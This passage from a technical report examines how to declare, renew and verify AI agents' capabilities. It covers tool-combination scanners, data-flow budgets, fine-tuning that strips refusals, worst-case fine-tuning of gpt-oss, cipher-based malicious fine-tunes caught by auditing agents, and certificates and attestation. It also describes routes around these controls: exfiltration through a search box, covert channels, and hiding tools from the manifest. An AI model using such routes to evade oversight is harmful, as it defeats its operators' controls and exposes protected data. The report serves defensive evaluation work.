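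Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made a similar count for agent skills in *When Safe Skills Collide*, which also shows how many false alarms a simple method produces. They labelled each of 1,520 skills from the ClawHub marketplace with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and drew up ten forbidden combinations. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations. Their scanner flagged 47,075 (22%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

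The scanner assigned capabilities by matching patterns in text, so it could mistake a mention of a capability for the capability itself. The researchers therefore reviewed a sample of 200 matches by hand, with help from two language models. They estimate that 18% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so this implies at most about 7% of all pairs were risky. That is much less than the 22% the scanner flagged, but all of those pairs would pass a check of each skill separately.

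Checking pairs of skills is enough under this policy because every forbidden combination either consists of two capabilities or contains a forbidden pair. A policy that forbade three capabilities together but allowed any two of them would require checking larger groups of skills or computing the closure of everything installed.

### Limiting where data can go

The developer of the accounts agent could remove its email tool, but then clerks would have to go back to sending every message themselves. The developer could instead keep both tools and control which data can reach which destination. *ChainCaps*, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and applies this kind of control.

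ChainCaps attaches a budget to every piece of data, which is a list of the places it may go. When a tool produces something new, the result may go only where all of its ingredients may go and where the tool's own limit allows:

B(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input₁) ∩ … ∩ B(inputₖ)

Here B is the budget and Pass(tool) is the tool's limit. Each step can shrink the budget but can't add a destination. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a confidential salary spreadsheet together with public figures. The spreadsheet's budget allows the agent only to display the data to the user. The summary has the same limit, so ChainCaps blocks an attempt to email it. An authorised person can make an exception with a signed, single-use token.

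ChainCaps can't detect which parts of its context a model used to write an email, so it treats the email as if it drew on all of them. After the accounts agent has read a confidential record, ChainCaps would block even an email that only gives the office's opening hours. On difficult but legitimate tasks, this approach led to false alarms in 45% of cases. Starting each task with a fresh session reduced that to 20%.

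Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs each. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. Agents using it still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks, and it added 0.13 milliseconds to a typical tool call.

These results depend on the manifests, which in ChainCaps record where data comes from, where each tool can send it and what limits apply. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 91% with manifests written from a checklist and 27% with naive ones. With the naive manifests, the agents also completed only half of the harmless tasks. A manifest is itself a declaration, so a tool with an undeclared effect can defeat the protection.

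The guarantee covers only data movements that the program can detect. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved a shell, a script saved to run later, or instructions hidden in outside content. The guarantee also excludes covert channels and information carried in a model's hidden state. ChainCaps controls where data goes, but not what the agent uses it for. If the company allows the accounts agent to email suppliers about their own accounts, ChainCaps will not stop it from agreeing new payment terms with them.

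With ChainCaps in place, the developer could declare that the agent can't send supplier records outside the company, as long as the declaration names the control that the claim depends on.

### Rules nobody has written down

A closure contains only the capabilities that its rules can derive. If the auditor hadn't thought of the rule about holding conversations, the calculation would not have shown that the accounts agent can agree new payment terms. An answer of "safe" means only that no forbidden capability is reachable under the listed rules. This is a serious weakness when looking for undeclared capabilities, because the combinations that nobody thought to declare are likely to be missing from the rules too.

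Software can learn some rules from records of tool use, which is how Spera found joint dependencies. But those records contain only combinations that an agent has already used. Spera also lists the number of records needed to learn the rules reliably as an open problem.

Broad rules leave fewer gaps. The rule "any tool that reads private data, plus any tool that sends data out, allows data export" covers thousands of tool combinations, including combinations with tools that don't exist yet. To apply such rules, the auditor must label each tool's effects correctly, which is difficult when descriptions and code disagree. Broad rules also raise more false alarms. Wang and colleagues' scanner, for example, flagged 22% of skill pairs.

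Whether two tools combine can also depend on the task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives the example of a skill that indexes files and another that writes reports. In one task they don't interact, while in another the file names found by the indexing skill end up in the report. A rule that always links the two would raise false alarms, but omitting the rule would miss the cases where they do connect.

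Spera's model also assumes that a capability remains available once the agent has reached it. That is reasonable for read access to a database, but not for a single-use approval code. A closure can therefore include combinations that the agent could never complete because an earlier step used up something it needed later. When a developer claims that an agent lacks a capability, overestimating what the agent can do is safer than underestimating it, but the developer may have to investigate many combinations that don't work.

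### Shells and browsers

A shell makes the list of capabilities open-ended. The manifest may contain one entry, "run a command", but that command can start any program on the machine, and the agent can write new programs, so an auditor can't write a rule for each one. A browser causes a similar problem, because every website with a form is in effect another tool. A supplier register, a file-sharing service and a bank's login page all appear in the manifest as "open a web page".

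Removing narrower tools can leave their effects reachable if the agent still has a shell. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a coding agent list and classify the 143 tools available to it in one session. Five of ten kinds of effect remained reachable through the shell after all other tools with those effects were removed. The other five, which included publishing something and contacting a person, required credentials that the shell didn't have. These results come from a single session, and nobody audited the agent's classification.

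Still, the result suggests that the developer of such an agent can assume the shell can do anything its surroundings don't prevent, and write a declaration that describes those surroundings: the files it can open, the network addresses it can reach and the accounts it can log in to. For example, a reviewer can check the claim that the agent can't change supplier records because its database account is read-only and it has no other credentials. It is of little use to declare only that an agent with a shell has no tool for changing those records.

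This approach often produces an uncomfortably broad declaration. If the accounts agent has a shell, read access to the supplier records and an unrestricted internet connection, its closure includes data export, regardless of its purpose. To declare less, the developer has to restrict the agent, for example by replacing the shell with a few fixed commands or limiting the browser to the supplier register. Even with the browser limited, the agent can still send confidential text out of the company through the register's search box, as described in the first section.

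A list of tools can also be open-ended because some agents write new tools for themselves and keep them for later tasks, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes. The starting set for such an agent can grow after the auditor has calculated its closure.

### When a new model makes a combination work

A closure treats a combination as either available or unavailable, but a real agent may complete it only some of the time. If a combination takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all ten in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). If a new model with the same tools and permissions gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete all ten in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰), even though the closure hasn't changed.

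A developer who tested the old agent a few dozen times might have seen no successes and declared the capability absent. After a model upgrade, that declaration could be badly wrong even if the tools stayed the same. The closure would at least have included the combination as one to test again.

The experiments on tool combinations provide more evidence about models' willingness to carry out unsafe requests than about their ability to do so. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same skills and the same unsafe two-step request, nine times each. Haiku 4.5 attempted both steps every time, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 attempted only the first step in eight trials and refused in the other. Six models from other companies complied with the same request in 11 of 18 trials with the risky pair of skills installed, and in 17 of 18 with no skills. The pair therefore didn't make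 the models more willing, although it can still give them tools they would otherwise lack.

Zhao and colleagues also found large differences between models. With the same prompts and client programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked data in 75 attempts each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it in 53 of 75. Upgrading the model can make an agent safer in practice. In the tests without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded 68% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% against the newer Sonnet 4.6. But a refusal reflects the model's propensity, so it doesn't show that the agent lacks the capability.

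## How fine-tuning and updates make a declaration out of date

Developers change an agent's model by replacing it or training it further. Suppose the accounts agent's developer fine-tunes its model on 5,000 old invoices to handle unusual layouts better. The scaffold, tools, permissions and token budget stay the same. The agent can still read invoices, probably better than before. But any claim that the agent can't do something, if it was based on failed attempts, now describes a model the company no longer uses.

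### Three effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change an agent's test results in three ways:

- It can add skill, so that the model succeeds at tasks it couldn't do before.
- It can remove refusals, so that the model does things it was already able to do but used to decline.
- It can damage skill, usually at tasks unlike those in the training data.

Fine-tuning or an update can teach an agent to do something its declaration correctly said it couldn't do, which makes the declaration false. If the model succeeds only because its refusals were removed, the declaration was already false, and the tester had mistaken unwillingness for inability. Fine-tuning or an update can also damage a skill, so that the agent can no longer do something the declaration says it can, such as draft an email.

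A tester can partly separate these effects by scoring three versions of the model on the same task. Let R be the score of the original model, H its score after training that only removes refusals, and F the score of the fine-tuned model, assuming that it doesn't refuse either. Then:

F − R = (H − R) + (F − H)

The first bracket is the effect of refusals and the second is the change in skill. For instance, if the scores are 5%, 40% and 48%, refusals account for 35 of the 43 points and skill for 8. Those 8 points could still come from a hidden skill that the training revealed rather than taught. The tester needs to do this for each task separately, because an average can hide a gain on one task and a loss on another.

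Most studies of fine-tuning and safety instead count how many harmful requests a model fulfils before and after fine-tuning, which mainly measures refusals.

### The same recipe can give different results

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such counts are in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless collections of general questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further experiment on Llama, these runs produced 150 versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another model judged whether the version had fulfilled each one.

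Fine-tuning on the harmless data substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that both models fulfilled, but the size of the increase depended on the random seed. The variation was largest among Llama models trained on the same data for four passes, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer would describe all of these models in the same words, so a developer who retrains a model with the same recipe can't assume that the old test results still apply.

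In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the training questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. The share of fulfilled requests rose much less, so the new content seems to matter more than the training process. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the share fell, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards to the process.

None of these figures shows that a model became more capable. The judge counts a request as fulfilled if the answer gives substantial help, but nobody checks whether the help would work. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a vague remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. Code for a cyber-attack could also count even if it doesn't run.

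### Why safety scores need a capability baseline

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It argues that researchers should fine-tune a model for a definite purpose and measure whether it got better at that purpose before interpreting its safety score. Otherwise, they may be studying a badly trained model that nobody would deploy.

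They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Four have answers that software can check: school mathematics (GSM8k), school science (ARC), harder science questions (Science10k) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). To test safety, they used 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and had a model called Llama Guard judge the responses. The table gives some results for the most accurate version of each fine-tuned model.

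| Model and training data | Accuracy before and after | Responses judged harmful, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, GSM8k | 46% → 68% | 5% → 7% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 48% → 74% | 5% → 4% |
| Llama 1B, BoolQ | 42% → 87% | 9% → 17% |
| Qwen 4B, BoolQ | 87% → 90% | 27% → 5% |
| Qwen 4B, ARC | 78% → 87% | 27% → 49% |
| Qwen 8B, ARC | 86% → 91% | 7% → 36% |

The alarming results in the two ARC rows may mostly reflect damage to the models. ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and some of the fine-tuned models then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Someone who saw only the last column might think the Qwen models had become much more dangerous, when they had partly lost the ability to write a sentence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how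 unlikely a text is according to another language model, because gibberish usually has high perplexity.

Llama 1B's original 42% accuracy on BoolQ is worse than guessing between yes and no, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format. Some of its gain may come from better formatting rather than better reading.

The choice of benchmark can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on another of the four benchmarks. The study helps researchers interpret safety scores, but it doesn't test dangerous skills. Its accuracy figures cover only the task each model was trained for, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become better at hacking.

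Damage from ordinary fine-tuning can also be mistaken for an attack. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares models trained on poisoned data with clean models, which were trained on the same examples without the poison. On a verse-writing task, the original model scored 1.91, and the clean models scored 0.81 to 0.89 lower. The poisoned models all scored within 0.10 of their clean counterparts, so almost all of the loss came from fine-tuning.

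Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), one such method lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving its general abilities. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. So if a declaration says that a model lacks hazardous knowledge because of unlearning, a customer's harmless fine-tuning could make the declaration false.

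### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control over later fine-tuning, so before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what others could achieve by training the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

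They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to add skill in two fields:

- In biology, they trained the model to work with a web browser and gave it specialist questions and answers. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for it to find.
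- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises with a command line and a browser, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

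Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

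The hacking scores barely changed. The gain on professional exercises was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the browser and the removal of refusals. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model's failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that fine-tuning can expose existing skills than that it can add new ones. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, so a model with less of that training might have gained more.

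### What the estimate bounds, and for how long

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would carry little marginal risk, meaning it would add little to what people could already do with other open models. The comparison slightly overstated that risk, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way and so underestimated their worst-case capabilities.

The experiment shows only what one team achieved with particular methods, so the claim about marginal risk doesn't rule out someone making gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate what tests of this kind show when they describe them as giving tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. Wallace and colleagues list ways they may have fallen short: their training data was small and patchy, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had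 filtered out of the original training data.

They did try several other methods on the hacking tests, including training on successful runs by a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four points. This makes it less likely that an easy improvement existed in August 2025, but doesn't rule out improvements from later methods. An attacker today could train the model on demonstrations from much stronger models or use a better scaffold. Because the weights are still available to download, the best performance anyone can get from them can only stay the same or rise.

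The marginal risk can fall at the same time, because an attacker has less reason to use gpt-oss once a more capable open model is available. The claim that gpt-oss adds little risk therefore gets safer as other models overtake it, even as improving methods weaken the claim that it can't do something. A developer should date both claims and renew them separately. Wallace and colleagues warn against considering only marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

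Researchers disagree about whether filtering the original training data makes a claim that a model lacks a capability stay true for longer. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but after further training to remove its refusals, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Tse and colleagues cite more recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. These results may be compatible, since halving the data still leaves plenty to learn from. Filtering also doesn't help if an agent can look up the missing information with a search tool.

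### Current practice for open-weight models

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Testers should also consider other changes people could make to the weights, such as merging the model with another one, or quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. A full open release is appropriate only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the released model and likely modified versions.

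For models that fall short of this standard, they recommend releasing in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is still on the developer's servers, the developer can correct a wrong declaration by restricting access.

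The framework also lists "delta evaluation triggers", changes that should lead a developer to repeat the affected tests. These are material changes to the training data, later training methods, model architecture, tools and agent abilities, or the way the model is released. The triggers are close to a renewal rule for a declaration, but the framework doesn't define "material" and the list omits the token budget. The framework is a set of recommendations, so it isn't evidence that developers generally repeat tests after such changes.

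### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models on company servers. These companies can see the training data and test the fine-tuned model, but they can't have a person review every job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to do the review. The agent could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests, and write code. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

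Access to the training data matters because a malicious fine-tune can look harmless in ordinary tests. In one attack, the customer uses harmless examples to teach the model a secret code. The model still refuses harmful requests in plain English but answers them in the code. The auditing agent learned the code from the training data and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model didn't understand the question, but the fine-tuned model gave an answer, which the agent decoded.

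Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight kinds of attack and five benign jobs, with 20 audits of each.

| Auditor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with all the tools | 56.2% | 1% |
| One agent that can only read data and question models | 5.6% | 0% |
| Ten such agents, with another agent reviewing their reports | 49.4% | 0% |

The false-positive rates are less certain than they look. The 1% rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign jobs. Even if the audits had covered 100 independent jobs, a true rate of 3% could have produced no false alarms.

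A false-alarm rate of 1% could also be too high in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs are malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in twenty would point to a malicious job. The company could use the agent to choose jobs for closer inspection, but not to reject customers automatically.

Some of the high scores for benign jobs were partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Such a change in behaviour can make a declaration out of date even if the customer meant no harm.

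Other detectors examine the model's weights or internal activity. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports a method that compares changes in the weights with those in known harmful and harmless fine-tunes. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the method scored a harmful model higher than a benign one in about 99.5% of comparisons. *CANARY* (2026) uses the model's internal activity because tests of the model's answers detected harmful training data only when it made up at least 7.5% of the total. Such checks can take little compute. *Localize-and-Detect* estimates that its audit for poisoned data takes about half an hour on one processor once the developer has stored the original model's outputs.

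All these methods are meant to detect harmful training, but harmless training can also make a declaration out of date. *CANARY*'s detector gave no signal when the researchers fine-tuned a model to take on a harmless legal persona. That is correct for a detector of harm, but the lack of a signal isn't evidence that the model's abilities are unchanged. One of Egler and colleagues' benign jobs trained a model on data about proteins and disease. The auditor had to judge whether the job had made the model harmful, not whether it had made it better at biology. If the accounts agent's developer trained its model on records of bank transfers, an auditor could correctly find no attack and still miss a new ability to make payments.

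### The EU's compute threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new model if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Companies can't easily measure these effects, so the guidelines use computing power as an indicator. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

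If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, that a company above it has to document only its own changes, and that the guidelines aren't legally binding. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the Commission expects more companies to cross the threshold in future.

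The threshold doesn't track capability well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM8k from 46% to 68% with about 7,500 examples and at most five passes through them, or roughly 20 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

Even the lower of the two fallback values, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is more than 30,000 times as large. By contrast, OpenAI's far more ambitious hacking training for gpt-oss hardly improved the model. The threshold also counts only training, so a new scaffold, another tool or a larger token budget adds nothing to the total, although each can change what an agent can do.

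The threshold also applies only to changes made by other companies. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but a customer can't assume that a model has the same abilities as last year just because the law treats it as the same model.

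The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, because a company can calculate its computing power before it starts training, and the rule spares thousands of small businesses from duties meant for the makers of large models. But it would be a poor test of whether a declaration is still true.

### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct method in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre. They would score the original and modified models on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

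d₁ = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|

If d₁ is above some threshold, regulators could treat the modified model as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. They also consider using only the largest single change, d∞, but prefer the sum, d₁, because it accounts for every ability.

For a declaration, the largest change in any one ability (d∞) is more useful than the sum of the absolute changes (d₁). Suppose one update changes four abilities by 7, −8, 7 and 7 points, and another changes them by 2, −1, −1 and 25. Both have a d₁ of 29, but d∞ is 8 for the first and 25 for the second. If the fourth ability is hacking, the second update is much more likely to make a declaration that the agent cannot hack false. The developer should also compare each update with the version that testers examined, not with the previous update, because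 small changes can add up to a large one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubted that one would appear soon. The developer therefore has to test the model after fine-tuning it.

### When to renew a declaration

Repeating every test after every change would be expensive and often unnecessary. A workable rule is to record the evidence for each claim and recheck the claim when something that evidence depends on changes.

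For example, the accounts agent's read-only database account is evidence that it can't change a supplier's bank details. That evidence still holds with a new model, as long as a more capable model can't get around the access control. If the claim is based on 300 failed attempts, it depends on the model, scaffold, tools and token budget, so the developer needs to test again if any of them changes.

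| Change | Claims to renew | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New, fine-tuned or quantised weights | All claims based on the model's successes or failures | Ordinary tasks, to find damage; attempts at the denied tasks, with refusals removed if possible |
| New scaffold or standing prompt | The same | The same tasks, with the new scaffold tuned for the denied ones |
| New tool or wider permission | Claims based on code, permissions or failed attempts | Comparison of description and code; a new closure; attempts at anything newly reachable |
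| Larger token budget or more attempts | Claims that state a lower limit | None if earlier runs already went that far; otherwise longer runs |
| Tool removed or permission narrowed | Claims of presence | Ordinary tasks |
| Weights published, or customers allowed to fine-tune | Claims based on refusals or failed attempts | Worst-case fine-tuning |
| New hardware or storage format with identical outputs | None | A check that the outputs really are identical |

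A developer who updates a model every week could start with a small test. One success on a task the declaration says the model cannot do would be enough to withdraw the claim, but 30 failures would be too few to renew a claim that the success rate is below 1%. Until the full test is finished, the developer could keep the old model in service or mark the claim as untested for the new one.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems suggest a way to reduce the work. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that a change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned and assessed it in advance. The accounts agent's developer could similarly test the agent with every tool it might add this year and declare the results for the whole set. This works for tools, permissions and token budgets, which the developer can specify beforehand, but not for future fine-tuning, because nobody can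 reliably predict what the fine-tuned model will be able to do.

The rule also depends on the developer knowing that something has changed, and a supplier may replace a model without notice. Some claims need an expiry date even if the agent stays the same, because attackers' methods improve. A claim that the agent has no tool for making payments can stand until someone changes the tools, but a claim that skilled fraudsters failed to manipulate it in December 2026 will be much weaker evidence of its resistance to fraudsters a year later.

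## Checking that the running agent is the one that was tested

Even a recently renewed declaration describes the agent the developer tested, which may not be the one customers are using. To rely on the declaration, a customer needs a way to check that it applies to the agent now running.

### Certificates tied to a list of tools

An ordinary digital certificate identifies the holder of a key and stays valid when the holder acquires new tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a "capability-bound certificate" that stops working when an agent's tools change. The evidence for the design comes from its inventor, Zhou, who works at Genupixel Technology and is the paper's only author.

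The certificate depends on a manifest with one entry per tool. Each entry has a name, a version, a hash and a set of permissions. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. With invented details, the accounts agent's manifest might look like this:

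| Tool | Version | What the hash covers | Permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an invoice | 1.4.0 | Source code | Read invoice files |
| Look up a supplier | 2.0.1 | Source code | Read supplier records, contact the company register |
| Draft an email | 3.2.0 | Public description (closed source) | Write to the drafts folder |

The issuer, such as the company's security team, makes the certificate as follows:

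1. It puts the entries in a fixed order and encoding, so that the same tools always produce the same bytes.
2. It hashes the whole list with SHA-256, a standard method that gives a 256-bit result.
3. It adds the model's provider, name and version, some limits on what the agent may access or delegate, and the dates between which the certificate is valid.
4. It signs the result.

Whenever the agent asks for access to something, checking software goes through four phases:

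1. It follows the signatures back to an issuer it trusts, and confirms that no certificate along the way grants more than the one above it.
2. It hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate's limits allow access to something this sensitive.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Suppose an administrator adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's key and logins stay the same. When the agent next requests supplier records, the software hashes a list of four tools instead of three, finds a mismatch and refuses access. It also refuses every other request, even those unrelated to the browser, until an authorized person issues a new certificate. That person has a good reason to reread the declaration, because the browser lets the agent send data outside the company.

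The checks are fast. Zhou measured about 5 microseconds to hash ten tools, and about 0.6 milliseconds for all the checks and record-keeping around one tool call. In a test with five cooperating agents, the full system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. But the system was built to catch these kinds of attacks, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

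### What a matching hash leaves open

Refusing access protects only the services that require the certificate. The company's database would reject the agent, but a public file-sharing site wouldn't require a certificate. If the agent had read a confidential invoice before it gained the browser, it could still upload the text there. The procedure also checks the tools only at each request, so an agent that gained a browser after one request and lost it before the next would pass both times.

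The software also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. If the operator's own software compiles that list, a dishonest operator can leave the browser off it.

For a closed-source tool such as the email drafter above, the hash covers only the public description (its name, version and input format). The vendor could add a feature that sends messages directly without changing the hash. Open source code solves only part of this problem, because the register that the supplier look-up contacts can change while the look-up's code stays the same. Zhou also suggests accepting a range of tool versions under one certificate, to avoid reissuing it after every update, but any new version within the range could then change what the agent can do without a new review.

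The certificate has no fields for the scaffold, the system prompt or the token budget. The accounts agent that changed bank details only with a larger token budget would therefore have the same certificate with either budget. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) fills one of these gaps by hashing the system prompt and comparing it with the approved version before each run. So far ATI is only a simulation, in which the same program runs and checks the agent.

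Even a complete and accurate manifest wouldn't show what the listed parts can do, as Zhou acknowledges for tools that run code. Zhou also proves that two agents can't gain extra permissions by pooling their certificates. But the agents can still pass data to each other, so the proof doesn't rule out the combined capabilities described earlier.

### Hardware attestation

The certificate names a model, but an operator can run a different one and sign its output with the same valid key. Showing that the named model ran requires other evidence, and the strongest practical evidence comes from the hardware.

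*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the basic technology, a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a chip that isolates the code running inside it. When the provider starts the model there, the hardware hashes the software and the weights and signs a report of the hashes. A customer compares these with the expected hashes. The software inside the environment can also sign each answer with a key that the report authenticates, which ties the answer to that model.

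In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how the protected environment affected the performance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single request at a time, it reduced output by 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, it reduced output by only 3%, although the wait for the first token grew by 16%.

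Customers then have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Someone also has to publish the hashes customers should expect, and outsiders have to be able to inspect the serving software. According to Zhou, most hosted models came without attestation in March 2026.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small simulation in which a change to the model's hash caused the system to mark the result as contested. A valid attestation report linked an outcome to a particular machine state, but a third party still couldn't rerun the model and expect the same output. Attestation also won't reveal that an agent has gained a new tool unless the report covers its tools, so it complements the manifest rather than replacing it.

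### Replaying recorded inputs

A verifier without special hardware can rerun the declared model on a recorded input and compare the answers. Even an honest provider's answers may differ slightly, because rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (2025) therefore uses a statistical test to judge whether the differences are numerical noise or the provider departed from the specification, for instance by using other weights or a different temperature.

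Zhou tested how repeatable hosted models are by sending prompts of six types to nine models from seven providers, with the temperature at zero. The score is the share of character positions at which two answers agree. The paper reports 5,400 calls, but 100 prompts with ten runs each would mean 9,000 calls for nine models.

| Model | Average agreement between two runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
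| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The most repeatable model scored 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable. Answers from different models agreed at 11.4% of positions on average, so a replay of Kimi K2.5 looks almost like an answer from a different model.

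Zhou applies the binomial bound from the first section to replay. If the answers match on all 200 independent prompts, we can be 99% confident that the running model would fail to match the declared one on at most 2.3% of similar prompts.

The bound requires an unbroken run of matches, which most of these models couldn't produce even when the provider is honest. At the best threshold for this score, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to 43%. The paper also reports that only about 2% of comparisons between different models pass. Together, these figures imply that around two in five comparisons of a model with itself would fail. Replay therefore works for models like Haiku 4.5 and for tasks with nearly fixed answers, such as writing code. For the others, a verifier would have to compare failure rates instead of requiring an unbroken run.

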